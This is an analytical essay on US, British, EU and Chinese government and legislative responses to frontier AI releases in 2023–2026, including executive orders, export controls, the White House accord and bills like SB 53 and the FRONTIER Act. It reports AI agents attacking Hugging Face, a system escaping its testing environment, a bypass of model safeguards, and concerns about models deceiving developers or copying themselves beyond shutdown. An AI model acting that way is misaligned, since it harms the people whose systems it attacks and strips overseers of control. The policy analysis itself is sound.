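Governments sometimes act after a release on plans they may have made before it. To judge whether a release prompted an action, it helps to check whether the government was already preparing it, whether officials named the release as their reason, and whether the action addressed cyber misuse, which most people feared from Mythos Preview, or loss of control. The stated reasons need some caution, because officials can cite a release to justify something they wanted anyway, as Sacks did with DeepSeek R1.

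### After ChatGPT and GPT-4

On 21 July 2023, about four months after GPT-4's release, the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The companies promised to test new models before release, with help from outside experts, and to protect unreleased weights from theft. The tests would cover biological weapons, hacking and whether a model could copy itself. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, and the text listed GPT-4 as one of those existing models. The White House didn't give GPT-4 as the reason for the commitments.

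On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents some control over industry. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to inform the government, describe how they protected the weights and share the results of safety tests, but they didn't need permission to release the model. The order's definition of a dangerous model included those that could help with weapons of mass destruction, automate hacking or evade human control through deception.

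Part of this was in preparation before ChatGPT. The White House published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, and the order's passages on discrimination and privacy continued that work. But the blueprint had nothing like a requirement to report very large training runs. ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably added frontier models to an existing agenda.

In April 2023 Britain gave £100 million to a taskforce on large general-purpose models, and ministers mentioned ChatGPT as an example. On 1 and 2 November it hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and listed problems of control, cybersecurity and biotechnology among their concerns. That week Britain turned its taskforce into the first AI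 Safety Institute, and the United States announced an institute of its own.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending the reporting requirement. Both institutes continued under new names, the British as AISI and the American as CAISI. The American institute kept its voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which MeriTalk dates to August 2024. Both governments therefore had people who knew how to test Mythos Preview when it appeared.

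### A meeting at the Treasury

The first government response to Mythos Preview came within hours of Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of the largest American banks that day to warn them about the model. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists among those summoned the chief executives of five banks that the financial system depends on: Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs.

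The government could act quickly because Anthropic had briefed senior officials before announcing the model, according to the Reuters report *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (Claims Journal, 2026). Most of the executives were also already in Washington for other meetings. Officials may have started planning before the public knew about Mythos Preview, but they were still reacting to the model.

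Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed that the meeting was about the model's cyber risks and said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic described the restriction as its own decision, so Hassett may have been claiming some credit for it. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence at the meeting as a sign that the concern about banks was separate from that dispute.

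The next step is harder to attribute to Mythos Preview. On 5 May, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let its staff examine models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* doesn't mention Mythos and describes the agreements as building on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to suit the Trump administration's priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Mythos may have sped up the negotiations, but the work was already well under way.

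### The order of 2 June

Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on 2 June, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement. He had been due to sign it on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand, so accounts that date the order to 21 May are wrong.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary procedure. They first had to create a classified benchmark of hacking ability and choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, then work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get access next.

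The 30 days come before the release to those partners, which may be well before the public launch. If the procedure had existed in the spring, the government could have had Mythos Preview from 8 March, 30 days before Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's own staff already had an early version by then, so the company could have met that date. But developers can skip the procedure, and the order gives officials no power to stop a release if they find something alarming during the 30 days.

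Under Trump's order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits how officials may interpret that section but does not remove powers that agencies have under other laws, a distinction that became important ten days later. Another clause of the order expressly preserves those powers.

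Most of the order concerns defence against hackers. Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. He told other officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. On paper, this addresses the complaint that Anthropic's first partners were mostly very large companies. He also told prosecutors to prioritise crimes in which people use AI to break into computers.

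The order's text names no model, and the White House presented it as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep America's lead in AI (*President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, White House, 2026). Journalists linked it to Mythos. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, for example, called the order an attempt to shore up defences as models like Mythos revealed serious flaws. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), in which the company wrote on 30 June that it had worked with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the order's approach. Ten weeks earlier was 21 April, two weeks after the Mythos announcement. Officials could have started work without Anthropic, but the timing and the order's focus on hacking make Mythos Preview the most likely cause.

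The law firm Skadden noted in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues) that Biden had also relied on companies to volunteer for safety testing three years earlier. It also warned that "voluntary" might be misleading, because a company that stayed out could be at a disadvantage when it bid for government contracts or hoped to become a trusted partner.

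### What changed between the drafts

Axios said the version Trump cancelled in May was stricter, and credited Sacks with keeping the framework voluntary and shortening the period of government access. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May.

Comparing the May draft with the final order resolves most of the apparent conflict. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, BGR, 2026). The draft allowed up to 90 days of access, which some in the industry had wanted to cut to 14, and the final order gave the commerce secretary a consulting role. Tech Policy Press reports that the draft was already voluntary and ruled out licensing, although some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the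 US agency that approves medicines. If Sacks defeated a compulsory scheme, he probably did so before the May draft. By the end of May, the dispute was mostly about how long officials could have access to a model.

Neither version dealt with loss of control. The benchmark measures how well a model hacks, so a model that deceives its operators but hacks poorly would fall below the threshold. The order also requires nothing of a company that uses a dangerous model internally without releasing it.

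### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had automatic filters to block hacking requests, while only selected members of Project Glasswing could use the less restricted Mythos 5. The American government and AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the launch.

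At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

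Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The administration said Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic hadn't taken it seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, called the order a misunderstanding. It objected that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of one narrow weakness, and argued that the same standard would halt nearly all new frontier models.

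On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. The next day, senior technical staff from Anthropic attended a meeting at the Commerce Department, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, joined them. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence and legal authority.

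On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes him as citing "significant progress" in daily talks. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly, and Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its other partners, including those abroad.

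### The letter and its legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for exports that would not otherwise require one. The Commerce Department often sends such letters to chip makers that sell to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods that foreign military intelligence services might acquire.

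Lutnick's official reason was that second ground, a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. Reuters reported this reason, while Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports seem fair, since he named the kind of danger that the regulation requires but gave no evidence that it had arisen.

The law firm had several doubts. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Since 2009 it had advised companies that using software over the internet isn't an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access, which suggested that it didn't already have them. Finally, the regulation concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's letter covered foreigners from every country. A company that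 used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Lutnick withdrew the controls before the end of the month, so the legal questions may never get a clear answer.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reported speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic because of the company's quarrel with the Pentagon. Secrecy made this suspicion hard to disprove. The four House members asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities but remained unrestricted (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

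Anthropic reported that all eight other models it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the single exploit in Amazon's report. If that is accurate, an attacker gained almost nothing from the bypass. Anthropic proposed judging future bypasses by four criteria: how much they let an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easy they are to turn into a real attack, and how easy they are to find.

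Lutnick's defenders can reply that nobody knew this on 12 June. If the bypass had exposed everything Mythos 5 could do, each day of delay would have given attackers more time. Mayer Brown also accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis. These points justify a short emergency suspension better than the scope of the order. The order also cut off Mythos 5's users, who were defending critical software, even though the model wasn't open to the public and didn't depend on the filters Amazon had defeated.

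In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government assesses models independently. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He also testified that no other department had reviewed the letter, because such letters, unlike licence applications, don't need that review (S&P Global, 2026). This left unanswered one of the four members' questions, whether the 2018 act requires consultation and public notice before officials classify something as an emerging technology.

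### How voluntary the procedure became

The government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models after the company made several commitments. According to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for its current and future models. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if it failed to do so. Anthropic also offered government testers earlier access, help from its staff, and computing power for their research. It trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but interrupted harmless programming work more often.

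Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the June order's procedure. A company that doesn't follow this voluntary procedure therefore risks an export control that takes its product off the market overnight. Trump had ruled out a licensing system, but the government could use export controls to require licences from individual companies.

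OpenAI was affected before the Anthropic dispute was over. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, citing security concerns, had asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. It was the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, and about 20 companies got access the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

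Fortune (2026) observed that OpenAI described this as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, but Altman told employees that officials were approving customers one by one, according to Quartz (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a wide release, but Anthropic's partners had just experienced the problem OpenAI described.

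Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, matched Mythos Preview on one test of writing attacks while producing about a third as much text. In OpenAI's tests, it found flaws in two browsers but couldn't turn them into a complete attack by itself. These results gave officials reason to ask who would be able to use it. The next month, Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which no list of approved customers could have prevented.

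### The White House accord

After the July attack and September's warnings, the administration turned its attention to what models do inside the companies. On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

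The accord sets out four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities and misalignment, and takes steps to prevent them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these measures work. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings.

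This was the first American executive action of 2026 to address loss of control directly, and its clause about unintended hacking closely fits what happened in July. The accord contains no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Companies choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method, so two companies could pass very different tests. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the White House had moved towards lighter regulation while calls for stricter rules were growing. That is true of enforcement, but the accord covered more subjects than the June order, which dealt only with hacking ability.

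On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. On 4 October he created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on risks and opportunities within 120 days.

The accord's signatories got their first deadlines on 3 December, when they met administration officials. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's list. By 31 December, each company would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it would monitor its models. By 31 January 2027, it would have minimum internal standards and would "aim" for its board committee to have met. A company could complete all these steps towards oversight without anyone finding out whether its models are under control.

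### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain responded to Mythos Preview mainly through tests by AISI, which had existed since the Bletchley summit, so the government did not have to create anything new. Levi and colleagues consider the institute's role more institutionalised than that of its American counterpart, although companies can still refuse to take part. Central banks also reacted quickly. The Bank of Canada met the country's large lenders on 10 April, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting, according to Bloomberg.

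The ban in Lutnick's directive appears to have covered AISI's staff, since British officials are foreign nationals. A government that relies on American companies for access can therefore lose it through a decision in Washington unrelated to its own conduct.

In the first weeks after Mythos Preview was announced, European Union officials learned less about the model through their legal powers than British officials learned through voluntary access. The EU's AI Act already placed binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the code of practice that accompanies the act lists cyber offence and loss of control among the risks to assess. But the Commission's power to enforce those duties wasn't due to begin until August 2026, and in April it was unclear whether its AI Office had been able to examine the model at all.

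China and the United States held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two countries discussed AI again when Trump met Xi in September 2026. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November. The channel doesn't commit either country to slow AI development, but it could be useful if AI agents from one country attacked systems in the other, since a government might mistake a laboratory accident for a deliberate attack.

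### How much the releases caused

| Action | Already in preparation? | Did officials name a release? | Danger addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | No sign of it before ChatGPT | GPT-4, only as a yardstick | Both |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | The parts on discrimination and privacy | No | Both |
| Bletchley and the first institutes, November 2023 | No sign of it before ChatGPT | ChatGPT, as an example | Both |
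| Meetings with banks, April 2026 | No | Yes, Mythos Preview | Cyber misuse |
| AISI's tests of Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes, the institute dated from 2023 | Yes, it was the model under test | Both |
| CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Yes, on the basis of earlier agreements | No | National security risks in general |
| Order of 2 June 2026 | Probably not before Mythos Preview | No | Cyber misuse |
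| Fable 5 directive, 12 June 2026 | No | Yes, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Cyber misuse, by foreign militaries |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June 2026 | Yes, officials asked before the release | Yes, GPT-5.6 | Cyber misuse |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No sign of it before the July attack | No | Both |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | Partly, through the 2024 talks | No; it came out of a summit | AI incidents |

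The Fable 5 directive has the clearest link to a release, because it restricted the released model itself. But its immediate cause was Amazon's report, and the government had not objected in the three days the model had been public.

Mythos Preview probably caused the June order, but mainly by affecting its timing. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after the Mythos announcement, and GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated attack just as often. If Anthropic had never built Mythos Preview, officials would probably have had similar evidence within weeks. But that evidence would have come from a model the public could already use, and no developer would have warned officials first.

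## What legislatures proposed and passed

President Trump signed his June order eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Legislatures usually take longer. By early December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had binding laws on frontier AI. The US Congress had many bills on catastrophic risk before it but had passed none.

### Published safety plans and incident reports

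The lightest rules require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the government. California's SB 53, written by State Senator Scott Wiener and in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, from State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027.

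The main objection is that a company can comply by publishing a weak plan, because neither law requires an outsider to check it. SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, and OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI might still have had to report it under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls.

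Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, was much stronger. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. The legislature passed it in August 2024 despite heavy lobbying by AI companies, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting.

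Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. In their final report, in June 2025, they favoured openness, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener expanded SB 53 along those lines, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. The new law dropped the vetoed bill's duty of care, shutdown requirement and audits. But like that bill, it covers only the largest models, so Newsom's objection about size probably wasn't decisive. The lighter duties better explain his change of mind.

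Model releases don't explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, while Newsom was considering SB 1047, and he vetoed the bill anyway. He signed SB 53 seven weeks after the release of GPT-5, which many people had found disappointing.

### Independent audits

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026, and it became law in July. According to Mother Jones, from 2028 the law requires third-party audits of whether developers follow their own safety plans. On 9 September California enacted SB 813, which The Straits Times calls the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. The version that State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in early 2025 offered certified developers some protection from lawsuits, and critics feared that companies would use certification as a legal shield.

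The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer, each of which also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
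|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an annual audit |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Keep a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time |

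Any loss of control would count as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack. A laboratory that spent $5 billion before it had any sales would not have to undergo the audit. A new under secretary of commerce could raise the thresholds but apparently not lower them, so the government could not easily apply the rules to a developer that reached the frontier with less computing power.

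The verifier's standard is also open to question. To meet it, a developer must reduce a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh that risk. The greater the benefits a company can plausibly promise, the more danger it may impose on people who never agreed to it.

Most opposition has been to a different part of the bill, which would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. On 4 June, Obernolte and Trahan had published a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which included a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. The House Democrats' AI commission opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze. Sacha Haworth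 of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

Supporters reply that developers need a single national standard. A single standard would save companies some work, but it might not save much because the three state laws are similar. A weak federal standard would also stop states from passing stronger laws.

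The bill went to two House committees in July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and neither had voted on it by August, according to Mother Jones. In November Trahan began rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, and she added provisions for disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Unless Congress passes the bill before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

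### Power to order a shutdown

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, preferred a switch that only the companies would control.

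A company that controls the off switch for its own model has to notice a problem before it can act, and OpenAI was slow to notice one in July. Government control carries a different risk, that customers will lose access to a model, as Anthropic's customers did in June when Fable 5 went offline because of a letter from the commerce secretary.

The FRONTIER Act tries to limit that danger. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days at most. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could challenge a final order in court. The bill would make this the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But the June letter was officially about foreign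 military intelligence, so a future secretary could perhaps still use the same method.

Stephen Casper of the Harvard Kennedy School doubts that a switch would work in every emergency. He told Mother Jones that he knew of no company that had rehearsed a shutdown with "anything equivalent to a fire drill". He also fears that within months a model could copy itself to outside servers, where a developer's switch would not reach it. The lack of rehearsal is an argument for regular drills, but none of these bills can solve the problem of a model copying itself to outside servers.

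None of the shutdown proposals had become law by early December. Kennedy planned to ask the Senate on 16 September to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. He told Everett and Gold (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026) that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections and unlikely afterwards.

### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

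The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT. Its draft sorted AI systems by use, with strict rules for uses such as screening job applicants and almost none for uses such as filtering spam, so a model that could do both didn't fit. National governments had noticed the problem before ChatGPT, but the position they agreed on in December 2022, a week after its release, left most of the details for later.

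ChatGPT made it much harder to ignore the gap in how the EU's draft AI Act covered general-purpose models. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add specific duties for developers of these models. In November France, Germany and Italy opposed these duties, partly to protect European start-ups, and asked for codes of conduct instead. In December negotiators agreed on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those that pose "systemic risk".

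Every developer covered must document its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open models. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. When negotiators chose this figure, GPT-4 was one of the few models thought to exceed it. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the act's timetable gave the Commission power to enforce them a year later.

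ChatGPT's release changed what the AI Act covers, which is the clearest case of a release changing a law. It did not affect whether Europe would have such a law, and it could change the Act's coverage because negotiators already had a text to amend.

### A moratorium

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the government had an agency to protect the public from AI risks. Unlike the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, the bill defines superintelligence. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission, and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down.

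The best models of 2026 arguably met the bill's first two criteria. If a model has to meet all of them, a developer might not know it had built something illegal until it tried and failed to switch the model off. If one is enough, the ban could cover products already on sale. Opponents also argue that China would continue developing AI, and President Trump would almost certainly veto the bill. By early December the bill had not become law, and Sanders was calling for the government to treat AI development as a national emergency.

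### Congress from July to December

The bill with the best chance of passing in 2026 was being written by the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee. Thune said in July that it would address "catastrophic risks".

In September, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put pressure on lawmakers to finish legislation. Some who rarely took a strong position on AI joined the calls for new rules, The Straits Times reported. The Democrats included Patty Murray, Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly. Among the Republicans, Moran said Congress couldn't ignore the realities of AI, and Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session.

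Gold (2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bipartisan AI safety bill within a week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). A day later, she reported that the senators disagreed about how far the bill should go (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*).

*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) describes a bill that senators from both parties were considering. It would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. A company could go to court if the government wanted to block a release. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks. Its duty to take reasonable steps resembles the one in SB 1047, which California's Democratic governor had rejected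 two years earlier.

*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement, and both he and Klobuchar ruled out committee action before the election. In November, Cruz hoped for common ground in the next Congress.

Democrats won both chambers in November but would not control either until January. On 25 November, a day after Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their best models couldn't be released safely, four senators demanded action. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) quotes Brian Schatz as calling it "absolutely indefensible" to leave the matter until the following year. Kelly wanted safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies, Chris Van Hollen said that Congress must step up, and Sanders wanted an immediate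 pause in advanced development. All four treated the matter as urgent, but they did not agree on a rule.

On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that there was still no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law or whether federal rules should override state ones.

### Whether releases drive legislation

Models were released so often in 2026 that almost any bill could seem to be a response to one. Between 7 April and 30 September, people outside the developers got access to at least six notable models: Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Fable 5, GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra. About four-fifths of the days in that period fell within 30 days after outsiders got access to one of these models, so a bill's timing is weak evidence that a release caused it. Sponsors' stated reasons are more informative, though politicians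 also pick whichever example helps their case.

| Proposal | First public version | A notable event before it | What its supporters cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for the developers of foundation models | June 2023 | Release of GPT-4, three months earlier | Releases, especially ChatGPT |
| SB 1047 | February 2024 | Release of GPT-4, eleven months earlier | Possible future harm |
| SB 53, expanded version | July 2025 | Release of DeepSeek R1, about six months earlier | The experts' report |
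| Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill | September 2025 | Release of GPT-5, seven weeks earlier | By September 2026, incidents |
| Great American AI Act, draft | 4 June 2026 | Announcement of Mythos Preview, eight weeks earlier | Rapid progress in general |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July 2026 | OpenAI's disclosure of the July attack, the same week | Progress in general; one sponsor cited the incident |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | Coxon's resignation, the same month | Warnings by people who build AI |
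| Four senators' demands | 25 November 2026 | Report on laboratory staff, a day earlier | Warnings by employees |

American lawmakers in 2026 more often cited incidents and warnings than a particular release. When the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But that incident can't have prompted the bill, because Obernolte and Trahan had published the draft it was based on seven weeks earlier. Mythos Preview is a more plausible influence on the draft, but ArcaMax called the draft "long-expected", so they had probably started work on it before April.

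Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had also proposed a bill in September 2025 to create a federal programme for assessing advanced AI systems. A year later they asked congressional leaders for a vote on it, writing that attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubts (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

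Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Mother Jones that the prospects for a safety bill improved over the summer as policymakers learned about the cyber risks of Mythos-class models. But he said the extra urgency wasn't enough to overcome partisan gridlock.

### Why attention seldom becomes federal law

In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a recognised problem and several ready proposals by September 2026, but lacked the political conditions to pass one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. House Speaker Mike Johnson planned no action on AI before a six-week recess, and Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Trump also said existing powers were enough, which suggested he would veto new rules.

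The election makes it easier to pass a bill but not to override a veto. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House, so they will need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. If everyone votes, an override would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, also divides people who otherwise agree. Many Republicans and companies want a federal bill mainly because it would preempt state laws, while many Democrats would rather have no federal law than lose the state ones. Some Republicans also oppose preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) profiles Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who proposed a law much like SB 53. The White House opposed it in February, and it died in the state senate. Fiefia signed the June letter against the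 federal freeze, and a week later he beat a sitting senator from his own party with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

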